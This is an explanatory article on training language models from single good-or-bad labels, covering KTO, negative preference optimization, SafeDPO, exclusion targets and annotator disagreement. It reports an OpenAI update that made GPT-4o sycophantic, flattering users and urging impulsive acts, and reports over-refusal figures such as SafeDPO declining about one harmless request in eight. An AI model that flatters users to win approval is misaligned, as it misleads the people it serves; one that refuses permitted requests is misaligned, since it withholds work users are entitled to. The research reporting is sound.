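# Training language models on good and bad labels for single outputs: unlikelihood training, KTO, negative preference optimization and safety classifiers as rewards

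## Labels on single outputs and what they are meant to teach

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. They then train it again, on far less data, using feedback on its answers to make them useful and safe. In the best-known methods, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Other methods need only a single-output label, which marks one response to one prompt as good or bad without comparing it to another response.

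Safety work routinely produces good-or-bad labels for single outputs, as when a moderator flags an answer or a tester notes that a model explained how to make a weapon. People who have these flags usually want the model to treat such answers as ruled out, not just to give them less often. Whether the labels can teach that depends on how training changes the model's output probabilities.

### How a model assigns probability to a response

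A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total, so every probability is positive and they sum to one. The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response.

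The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write it as

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k}\pi(y_k\mid x,\,y_{<k})$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, y_k its k-th token and y_{<k} the tokens before that one. A response of 40 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.015. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (here 40 × ln 0.9, or about −4.2).

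At each step, the model divides the probability of the text so far among the possible next tokens, so the probabilities of all complete responses to a prompt sum to one, provided the model always stops. As Razin and colleagues point out, when training lowers the probability of one response, the probability of others must rise, and those responses may be worse.

### One request, three responses

Suppose a user asks which household cleaning products to combine to make a poisonous gas. Response A warns that some combinations are dangerous, explains how to store and use cleaners safely, and tells the user what to do after exposure. Response B reads "I can't help with that." Response C names the products, the amounts and the method. For simplicity, let these be the only three responses the model can give, with invented probabilities before and after some training:

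| Response | Safety label | Before | After | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe and helpful | good | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.69 |
| B: curt refusal | good | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C: harmful | bad | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.10 |

Real evaluations sort answers in much the same way. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a refusal that adds a health warning and a harmless alternative counts as safe, as does a brief refusal with no content, while an answer with concrete steps counts as unsafe. Both refusals get the same label, although the first is plainly the better answer. *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024) ranks safe and helpful responses above safe but unhelpful ones, and puts detailed harmful ones last. A safety label alone does not distinguish helpful safe responses from unhelpful ones, so helpfulness needs its own signal.

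Researchers call the model in training the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses the next action. A language model fits this definition because it chooses the next token given all the earlier ones, as *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before this training stage, and the table's "Before" column holds its probabilities. The log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. For C, it is ln(0.10/0.30) = −1.10. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) call a scaled version of the log-ratio the implied reward, since they expect it to grow for desirable outputs and fall for undesirable ones during training.

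The KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average log-ratio, weighted by the policy's probabilities, which here is 0.40 × 0.69 + 0.50 × 0 + 0.10 × (−1.10), or about 0.17. It is zero only when the policy and reference model assign the same probabilities. Many methods penalize this distance because a policy trained to maximize a score without such a penalty can drift into ungrammatical text. The penalty is especially important for bad examples. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) found that a KL term was needed when training on rejected outputs but not when training on accepted ones.

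A loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. The ordinary prediction loss on a text is the negative logarithm of its probability, so C's loss rises from 1.20 to 2.30 over the training in the table. The gradient of a loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each of the network's parameters increases. A training step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same parameters produce every response, so a step computed from C alone also changes the probabilities of A, B and the answers to unrelated prompts.

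### What a comparison leaves out

Now add a second harmful answer, C′, which gives the same recipe more vaguely. An annotator who has to choose between C and C′ on safety will pick C′. The usual statistical treatment of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score r and sets the probability of that choice at

$$\sigma\big(r(C')-r(C)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

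The probability that C′ beats C is 0.88 whether their scores are −3 and −5 or 5 and 3. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The record "C′ beat C" is therefore consistent with both answers being fine or both being forbidden, whereas labeling each answer "bad" shows that both are forbidden.

Such pairs are common. For *Llama 2* (2023), the report on an open model family from Meta, annotators compared pairs of answers for safety and also recorded which answers were safe. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the pairs, both were safe in 47%, and the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe in the remaining 18%. The basic ranking loss did not take these safety labels into account, since it used only the difference between the two answers' scores.

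A common way to get single-output labels from comparison data is to mark each winner as desirable and each loser as undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this, though they call it "a naive assumption". By the same figures, applying this method to Meta's safety pairs would put a good label on an unsafe answer in 35% of pairs and a bad label on a safe answer in 47%.

This problem can fairly be attributed to the choice of pairs rather than to comparisons themselves. If annotators compare C with B and C′ with B, the data will push both harmful answers below the refusal. Only relative scores matter under the usual KL-penalized objective. Because the probabilities for a prompt sum to one, adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the best policy unchanged.

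An experiment by Razin and colleagues shows how much that choice can matter. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs by widening the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and the dispreferred response. For each unsafe prompt, they drew two answers from the model itself. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model broke ties. Because the starting models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. Although the training was meant only to increase refusals, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Lowering the probability of the dispreferred refusal had also lowered that of the similar, preferred one, and the probability shifted to compliant answers. When the researchers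 kept only the 5% of pairs whose two answers differed most in the model's internal representation, the refusal rate no longer fell.

A single-output label would have marked both refusals as good, and no training step would have lowered the probability of either. This is an argument for the information in such labels, but the losses that use them may still cause the same displacement. Razin and colleagues left open whether KTO, for example, does so.

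Human experts' choices leave similar gaps. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, had clinicians choose between two medical answers and also score each answer alone. In 46.0% of 5,162 comparisons, the chosen answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one. It scored lower in only 4.0%, so most of these cases were ties. The clinicians' choices seldom contradicted their safety scores, but often gave no information about them.

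Comparisons do have an advantage in consistency. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image aesthetics, tested comparisons against single ratings using the same images and experts, and comparisons did better on all four measures of agreement and ordering. Ratings, however, supplied a fixed scale, at least where the experts agreed.

Some projects collect both labels on single answers and rankings of pairs. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and then rank pairs of answers. They trained a cost model, which scores harmfulness, on both signals. They treated the safety label as a comparison with an imaginary answer whose cost is zero, exactly on the line between safe and unsafe. It is useful to think of any single-output label this way, as comparing the response with a fixed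 line instead of with another response. But training on both signals can lead the model to score an answer as unsafe when annotators labeled it safe. In a worked example in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), with about five responses to a prompt, the rankings push the cost of such an answer to about 0.1, just above the line.

### Four families of methods

Unlikelihood training is the oldest of the four approaches. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues devised it in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop models from repeating themselves. The method marks certain tokens as negative candidates and adds a penalty that grows with the probability the model gives them.

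Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on responses that are each labeled desirable or undesirable. It raises the log-ratios of desirable responses and lowers those of undesirable ones, relative to a shared baseline. An example loses its influence once its log-ratio is far from that baseline.

Negative preference optimization uses only bad examples. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) derived it in *Negative Preference Optimization* by removing the preferred response from the DPO loss. To make a model forget selected training data, they wanted a more stable method than gradient ascent, which raises the prediction loss on that data without limit.

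In the remaining family, a safety classifier supplies the reward. The policy generates responses, the classifier scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *Safety as a Budget* (2026), for example, a scorer estimates the probability that a response gives harmful help, that it refuses, and that it usefully addresses the request. These three outcomes correspond closely to C, B and A, respectively.

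### Three claims inside "categorically unacceptable"

A categorical prohibition is a rule that an output must never occur, even when there are good reasons for it. Saying that training has taught a model such a rule involves at least three claims, and a method can satisfy some of them but not others.

One claim is that the target distribution gives the bad output zero probability. The target is the distribution that perfect optimization of the training objective would produce. Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive a target by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by the probability that the response is good, then rescaling. If C is certainly bad, its share becomes zero, A rises to 0.20/0.70 (about 0.29) and B to about 0.71. An objective that only subtracts a finite penalty from C's score, and keeps the policy near the reference model with a KL term, leaves C with a smaller but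 still positive share. Algebra is enough to check the claim before any training. Even if the target is zero, the trained network still gives C some probability, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. Some sampling procedures set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, but they do not specifically exclude harmful answers, which consist mostly of ordinary tokens.

Another claim is that no gain in helpfulness can make up for a violation. Dai and colleagues began with a rule of this type: maximize helpfulness while every response keeps a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee that for all possible responses, so they limited the average cost instead. Under that limit, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. Suppose C has a cost of 2 while A and B each have a cost of −1. At the "Before" probabilities the average is 0.30 × 2 − 0.70 × 1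 = −0.1, which meets a limit of zero although 30% of the answers are harmful. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this kind of problem "safety compensation". Limits on averages can still work well in practice. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

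A stricter design in *Every Sample Counts* (2026) requires the probability of a refusal to exceed a threshold on every unsafe prompt, so a high probability on one prompt cannot make up for a low one on another. Any probability beyond the threshold can still be traded for helpfulness. The test for such a trade is to raise C's helpfulness score and check whether C's probability in the target rises.

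The last claim is that the rule holds on prompts unlike the training prompts. Each label applies to one response to one prompt. A tester may have flagged C as the answer to a blunt question in English, but the next user may ask for the same recipe in Welsh or as a scene in a play. The target on the training prompts does not determine how the network responds to these new requests. From their second round on, Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the model, and the successful attacks exposed weaknesses that the original prompts had not.

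*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes training as a game between an attacking and a defending model and proves that, at equilibrium, the defender answers any adversarial prompt safely. The proof does not guarantee that training reaches this equilibrium, so a trained model's safety still has to be measured by sampling its responses to new kinds of prompts and calculating the violation rate, the share of responses that break the rule. A model that refuses every prompt would have a violation rate of zero, so the rate means little without a count of the harmless requests that the model declined.

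## Deciding what "unacceptable" should mean in the training target

A "bad" label doesn't specify how large a penalty the training objective should apply. A finite penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every bad response. An infinite penalty outweighs any possible gain in helpfulness. Exclusion removes bad responses from the reference model's distribution and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The choice among these options sets the target distribution, which determines, in theory, whether training rules out bad outputs or only makes them rarer.

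### What a finite penalty leaves behind

Most reward-based training looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, and β is the price of each unit of KL divergence from the reference model. The best policy has a simple form. Multiply each of the reference model's probabilities by e^{r/β}, then divide by the total, Z, so that they sum to one:

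$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To check this, solve the formula for r, which gives r = β ln(π\*/π_ref) + β ln Z, and substitute it into J. The terms with π_ref cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on π, so J is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π\*.

Now give every bad response a reward of −C and every good one a reward of 0. (C is the size of the penalty from here on, and the harmful answer that had this letter in the earlier example is now "the recipe".) If the reference model breaks the rule with probability q on some prompt, the target breaks it with probability

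$$v=\frac{q\,e^{-C/\beta}}{(1-q)+q\,e^{-C/\beta}}$$

| C/β | v if q = 10% | v if q = 99.9% | v if q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.075% | 87% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 4.3% | 100% |

The values in the q = 10% column fall quickly but never reach zero, because e^{−C/β} is positive for every finite C. At C/β = 10, about one in 200,000 answers in the target is still bad.

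These figures assume that good and bad answers are equally helpful. If bad answers score h points higher on helpfulness, C − h replaces C. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a penalty of one point gives C/β = 10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that people prefer 73% of the time has a one-point advantage. A recipe with that modest advantage would cancel the whole penalty and return to its 10%. Lowering β does not help, because it magnifies the helpfulness gap as much as the penalty.

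A trainer can also choose a permitted violation rate and let that determine the penalty. Reducing the rate from 10% to 1% requires a C/β of ln 11, or about 2.4. Such limits usually apply to an average, so harmless responses can offset harmful ones, as in Safe RLHF. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) limits the share of bad cases instead.

Their method is for developers who fine-tune an already safe model on new data. In the main experiments, it allowed at most 5% of the safety examples to lose more than 0.1 in the log-probability of the safe answer, which is roughly a tenth of its probability. When half of the new data was harmful, the method outperformed earlier defenses on three models. It limits how often safety gets worse, but the trainer still accepts a set number of failures.

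### Prompts with no acceptable response

The penalty has no effect in the last column of the table. If every response to a prompt has a reward of −C, the factor e^{−C/β} cancels against Z, so the target equals the reference model however large C is. The label changes the target only for prompts where acceptable responses also have some probability.

A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, may come close to this by leaving almost no chance of a refusal. At q = 99.9%, a penalty of C/β = 5 still leaves 87% of the target's answers bad. If a trainer samples eight answers to such a prompt, all eight will be bad about 99% of the time, and identical labels give no reason to prefer one answer to another. Training the model on a few written refusals beforehand makes refusals more likely, so the penalty can shift probability toward them.

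Infinite penalties and exclusion also fail on a prompt whose responses are all certainly bad, because every term in Z is zero and the target is undefined. Losses that only lower the probability of listed bad outputs do change the model on such prompts, but the labels do not determine which outputs gain the lost probability.

### Making the penalty infinite

As C grows, the target's violation rate approaches zero wherever acceptable responses have some probability. But a reward of minus infinity is useless for direct training, because every network with a softmax output gives the recipe some probability. Its expected reward would be minus infinity whether it produced the recipe half the time or once in a billion answers.

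Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, found a way to train toward this target all the same. They begin with the strict rule that no response may be unsafe, replace the reward of every unsafe response with minus infinity, and obtain an optimum in which unsafe responses have probability zero. They prove that the finite-penalty optimum converges to this one as C goes to infinity. They also work out how large a finite C has to be to keep the violation probability below ε on every prompt. If acceptable responses have at least probability δ under the reference model, and helpfulness scores span at most R points, it is enough that

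$$C\;\ge\;R+\beta\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With β = 0.1, a span of 5 points and a permitted violation rate of one in a million, the required penalty is about 6.2 if δ is 0.9 and about 7.1 if δ is only 0.001. In both cases, most of the penalty is needed to outweigh helpfulness. If δ is zero, as with the all-bad prompt, no penalty is enough. Kim and colleagues consider their assumption about δ mild because a refusal is always possible, though a strong jailbreak can make it very improbable.

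The training data consist of pairs of answers, with a judgment of which is more helpful and a single-output safety label on each. SafeDPO keeps a pair if the more helpful answer is safe. If that answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, so that the safe answer becomes the winner. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. The loss on each remaining pair is the DPO loss with a margin:

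$$-\ln\sigma\big(\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)-\Delta\big)$$

Here ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the log-ratios of the winner and the loser, and the margin Δ applies only when the winner is safe and the loser is not. Under an infinite penalty, a safe answer beats an unsafe one with probability 1. No finite gap between the log-ratios gives that probability, so the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens. For the same reason, Δ does not change the theoretical optimum, as Kim and colleagues prove, but it does affect where real training stops. With β = 0.1, σ reaches 0.99 at a gap of 46 without a margin and 146 with Δ = 10.

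SafeDPO discards pairs in which both answers are unsafe, so it would lose two bad labels for each of the many such pairs in Meta's Llama 2 data.

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs and tested it on about 3,000 prompts. A separate cost model judged 97% of the answers harmless, and GPT-4 judged all of them harmless. Five human annotators, who saw two answers to each of 100 questions, rated 94.3% of the trained model's answers safe. The training target allowed no unsafe outputs, but the measured rate of unsafe answers was zero, 3% or 6%, depending on the judge. The annotators found only 49.9% of the trained model's answers helpful, compared with 86.8% for the model before this training, though 57% of the earlier model's answers were unsafe.

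The team also ran XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which resemble unsafe prompts in their wording:

| Training method | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Over-refusal on safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness comparisons | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose winner is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness comparisons | 81.5% | 4% |
| Safe RLHF (limit on average cost) | 84.5% | 3.2% |
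| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

The second row shows that it is not enough to stop rewarding unsafe answers. The model improved much more when training directly penalized them. The stricter target also led SafeDPO to refuse about one harmless request in eight, as the last row shows.

In another of their experiments, plain DPO on harmlessness comparisons gave 76.8% harmless answers on the main test set. Adding the margin, which depends on each answer's own safety label, raised this to 93.9%. Kim and colleagues call the gains from such margins modest and insufficient, but this margin closed most of the gap to SafeDPO's 97%.

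*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same loss from a finite penalty. It proves that every loss in a family, trained on helpfulness comparisons, has the finite-penalty policy as its optimum, provided the model is flexible enough. One member of the family is SafeDPO's loss with the penalty C in place of the margin Δ. The margin affects the optimum here but not in SafeDPO because the two results assume different data. In the original helpfulness comparisons an unsafe answer sometimes wins, so the optimum is a compromise that depends on C. After SafeDPO's swaps a safe answer always beats an unsafe one, so the optimum gives unsafe answers zero probability for any margin. In practice Nguyen and colleagues also swap and discard pairs, because a large C makes training numerically unstable.

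They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with values of C from 5 to 50. The model did best at C = 30, and from 40 on it lost helpfulness without becoming any safer, even though the formula for v implies that a larger penalty can only reduce violations. Kim and colleagues likewise found that a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness. The target describes the result of perfect optimization, so it is a poor guide to how a particular network responds to a larger penalty.

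An outside comparison was less favorable to SafeDPO. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained models from eight open families with several methods and tested them on four sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless ones. SafeDPO and plain DPO were among the safest methods, but they refused more harmless requests and gave lower-quality answers. Both also made the preferred answers less probable during training, as DPO had in Razin and colleagues' experiment. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned the settings of their own method but left the others at their published defaults, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. Still, plain DPO was about as safe as SafeDPO in their tests, which suggests that a zero in the target does not by itself make the trained model safer.

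### Exclusion as conditioning

Suppose someone draws many responses from the reference model and throws each one away with probability u, the probability that it is unacceptable. The responses that remain follow the distribution

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big(1-u(x,y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,\big(1-u(x,y')\big)}$$

By Bayes' rule, p is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the answer being acceptable. Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive their loss for bad examples from this target. Acceptable answers keep their relative probabilities, and an answer has probability zero only if u is exactly one.

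Suppose 10% of a model's answers are bad, and a classifier misses 2% of the bad ones and never flags a good one. Filtering leaves 0.2 percentage points of bad answers and 90 of good ones, so the target's violation rate is 0.2/90.2, or about 0.22%. Two kinds of error can produce this rate. If the classifier gives firm verdicts, it removes 98% of the bad probability, but each bad answer it misses becomes about 11% more likely than before, because the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. If the classifier instead gives every bad answer u = 0.98, each one keeps about a fiftieth of its old probability. Filtering again with the same classifier would lower the violation rate to about 0.004% in the second case but leave it at about 0.22% in the first.

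An uncertain exclusion is equivalent to a finite penalty, because multiplying by 1 − u has the same effect as a penalty with C/β = −ln(1 − u), which is 3.9 for u = 0.98 and 9.2 for u = 0.9999. If the objective also rewards helpfulness, a sufficiently helpful recipe can offset this penalty, unless u is one. An annotator's yes-or-no label, taken at face value, sets u to zero or one, so a label of "unacceptable" excludes the output completely even if the annotator was wrong.

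Writing a hard rule into the target is an older idea than the safety methods above. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) looked for the distribution that meets a set of requirements with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. A requirement could be distributional, such as "half of all biographies are about women", or pointwise, meaning that every output must satisfy it. They show that there is exactly one solution. When all the requirements are pointwise, it is proportional to a(x)b(x), where a is the original model's probability and b is one for outputs that meet the requirements and zero for all others. This is equivalent to excluding outputs with a classifier that is always certain. Their theorem also shows that targets with finite exponential weights, which correspond to finite penalties, can come arbitrarily close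 to this solution.

To train toward the target, they sample outputs and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its weight in the target. A forbidden output has weight zero, so training doesn't lower its probability directly. Its probability falls only because the permitted outputs become more likely.

Khalifa and colleagues tested 17 pointwise requirements on GPT-2. Nine required a particular word, four required a word from a topic list, and four required a certain verdict from a classifier, such as "very positive". After 30,000 steps, the average share of outputs that met the requirement was still rising but below 100%. In a further test, every biography had to be about a given field and half had to be about women. The trained models kept to the field in 92.9% of outputs for sports and 74.7% for science. The same mathematics applies to a safety rule, which forbids something instead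 of requiring it.

A rival method that maximized the reward minus a KL penalty met the 17 requirements slightly more often. But for the "very positive" requirement, 4,418 of its 10,000 outputs were the same sentence. Khalifa and colleagues remark that perfect compliance is trivial if variety does not matter, because a model can repeat one permitted sentence. Similarly, a model trained for safety could comply by refusing every request.

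*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) connects that collapse to how training measures distance from the target. The paper studies a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, which amounts to a penalty of one on wrong answers. It proves that the KL-regularized target becomes the filtered distribution as β goes to zero. But reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which is averaged over the policy's own outputs. This divergence is large when the policy produces outputs the target excludes, but it can stay small when the policy neglects many of the permitted ones. At β = 0 the KL term disappears, and nothing else in the objective preserves variety.

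The forward KL divergence instead averages over the target's outputs, so it heavily penalizes a policy that neglects good answers but only lightly penalizes one that produces bad answers. If a policy keeps the right proportions among good answers but gives bad ones a total probability of v, its forward divergence is −ln(1 − v), which is about 0.01 when v is 1%. Removing the last violations therefore improves the training objective very little.

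Kruszewski and colleagues compared these choices on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems, using a range of divergences between forward and reverse. Near the reverse end, a single attempt succeeded about as often as with standard reinforcement learning, but the model could no longer solve many hard problems within 256 attempts that the original model could sometimes solve. Near the forward end, the model solved the most problems within 256 attempts but was less reliable on any one problem. Because Lean checks proofs exactly, the remaining errors came from the approximation and not from the labels. Kruszewski and colleagues note that weaker adherence does little harm in theorem proving but would be more worrying in aligning a model's behavior.

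### Why a trained network does not reach zero

Even with a perfect classifier and a target of exactly zero, training can't bring a token's probability to zero, because softmax gives every token with a finite score, or logit, a positive probability. Once the probability is small, each further drop of 2.3 in the logit cuts it to about a tenth of its previous value. Reaching zero would take a logit of minus infinity, and a finite number of training steps produces only finite logits. The same is true of whole responses. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, conclude that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning or DPO can never fully eliminate any sequence.

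A program can strictly enforce a ban on a word by setting the forbidden token's probability to zero at each step, but this does not give the model's distribution conditioned on an acceptable answer. Suppose a model begins half its answers with "Mix" and half with "Sorry". The next token is forbidden 90% of the time after "Mix" and never after "Sorry". Conditioning on an acceptable answer leaves 0.05 for "Mix" and 0.50 for "Sorry", so 9% of the answers begin with "Mix". Blocking the forbidden token leaves that share at 50%, because the model has already generated the opening.

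Kim, Thonet and colleagues prove that in some cases no efficient model that writes one token at a time can match the filtered distribution exactly, assuming P ≠ NP, the widely held conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. They construct a model that writes down such a problem followed by a proposed solution, and a filter that keeps only correct solutions. An efficient model that matched the filtered distribution exactly would give a problem nonzero probability only if it had a solution, so its token probabilities could be used to tell quickly which problems are solvable. The proof does not establish that a rule against poison recipes is one of these cases.

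Their alternative is to filter answers when the model is in use, sampling until one passes. If the samples come from the reference model and the filter gives each a definite pass or fail, this reproduces the exclusion target exactly. It takes 1.1 attempts on average when 10% of answers are bad, but 1,000 when 99.9% are. Training the model toward the target first reduces the number of attempts but somewhat distorts the relative probabilities of acceptable answers. Training raised the share of samples that passed from 0.23% to 41.6% when every text had to contain the word "amazing", and from 0.5% to 30.6% when stories with a sad beginning had to end happily.

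Every answer that leaves this loop satisfies the filter. This guarantee holds only when the model is used with the filter, since the model on its own still produces violations. As Kim, Thonet and colleagues acknowledge, undesirable answers that the filter fails to recognize will still reach the user.

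## Collecting good and bad labels

Training on labels teaches a model to avoid whatever the people or programs that assigned them marked as bad. Developers get single-output labels mainly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, annotators who apply a written policy, preference pairs, and guard models, which are classifiers that check whether a prompt or response breaks a safety policy. "Bad" means something different for each source, and doesn't always mean anything close to "prohibited."

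### Users' thumbs

Many chat products let users mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. A thumbs-down means the user disliked the answer. Someone who asked for a poison recipe might well give the recipe a thumbs-up and a refusal a thumbs-down, which is the opposite of how both should be labeled for safety.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a milder case of the same problem. An update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

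OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI described thumbs data as a normal part of its training and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Sycophancy can also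 have other sources. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that when SmolLM3, a small open model, learned from example answers, before any preference training, the share of its answers that validated the user rose from 18.9% to 80.9% on one test.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The results of its standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well on all of these, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing this fault.

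Thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples may also come from different kinds of prompts. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes well but codes badly. Its thumbs-up examples will mostly be about writing and its thumbs-down examples about code, so a model trained on them could learn to associate "bad" with the topic. The paper's training method tries to correct for this mismatch.

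OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That makes thumbs-downs useful for finding answers that a reviewer should check against a written rule, but they can't replace the rule.

### Annotators applying a written policy

When annotators apply a written policy, "bad" means the annotator thought the answer broke a rule. This is the closest of the four meanings to a prohibition, but annotators interpret the rules differently.

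*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for disagreement between annotators: they may misunderstand the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or they may hold different values. The researchers studied DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations between a user and a model. For each annotator, they fitted a short list of if-then rules that predicted that person's labels, then compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels.

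Some annotators labeled the whole conversation instead of the model's response, so they marked an item unsafe if the user wrote something harmful, even when the model replied safely. In training data, this mistake would label a correct refusal as bad, and training would make that refusal less likely. Other annotators marked an answer unsafe because the model changed the subject without objecting to what the user had said, or because it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled such answers safe, but the policy didn't clearly cover them.

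Better instructions can fix the first mistake, and a clearer policy can settle many of the ambiguous cases. Differences in values are harder to resolve. In one conversation, a model suggested tea for a cough. Most college-educated annotators considered this unsafe, perhaps because it resembled medical advice, while most with a high school education or less considered it safe. Trainers usually take a majority vote, which makes a label from a split vote look as certain as one from a unanimous vote. A trainer who wants to rule out only clear violations could keep the individual votes and exclude answers on which annotators disagreed.

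Language models now do much of the labeling, and they disagree too. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers.

The wording of the policy also affects a model's labels. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested five models that use a written policy to judge records of an AI agent's actions. They replaced a strict policy, which used phrases such as "any violation", with a lenient one that covered the same risks but used phrases such as "clear and significant violations". The judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141 of 200, all from unsafe to safe. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary data because the main test sample contained far more ambiguous cases than the original dataset.

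A judge should respond to a change of that kind. The researchers also rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, which three human annotators confirmed. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to the start flipped 9.1% more of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts than running the same prompt again. With a larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, the move flipped no more verdicts than a rerun did. GPT-5.6-sol still reversed some verdicts on clear cases, though, so a trainer who uses a model as annotator should relabel a sample with a reworded policy.

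### Preference pairs split in two

Much of the evidence for learning from good and bad labels comes from preference pairs, with each preferred answer relabeled as desirable and each rejected answer as undesirable. "Undesirable" then means only that the answer lost a comparison, and the same answer would have been labeled desirable if it had been paired with a worse one.

The method also fixes the share of bad labels at half, however well the model behaves. Suppose 2% of a model's answers break a rule, and annotators always prefer an answer that keeps it. With two random answers per prompt, the loser breaks the rule in about 4% of pairs. The other 96% of "undesirable" answers are acceptable but less good than the other answer in the pair. A model trained on such data could learn a lot about style and accuracy but very little about the rule.

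Ethayarajh and colleagues call this method naive, but much of their evidence for KTO depends on it. They used Anthropic's HH data, SHP, OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback, which all record preferences. On this kind of data, KTO matched or outperformed DPO for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters.

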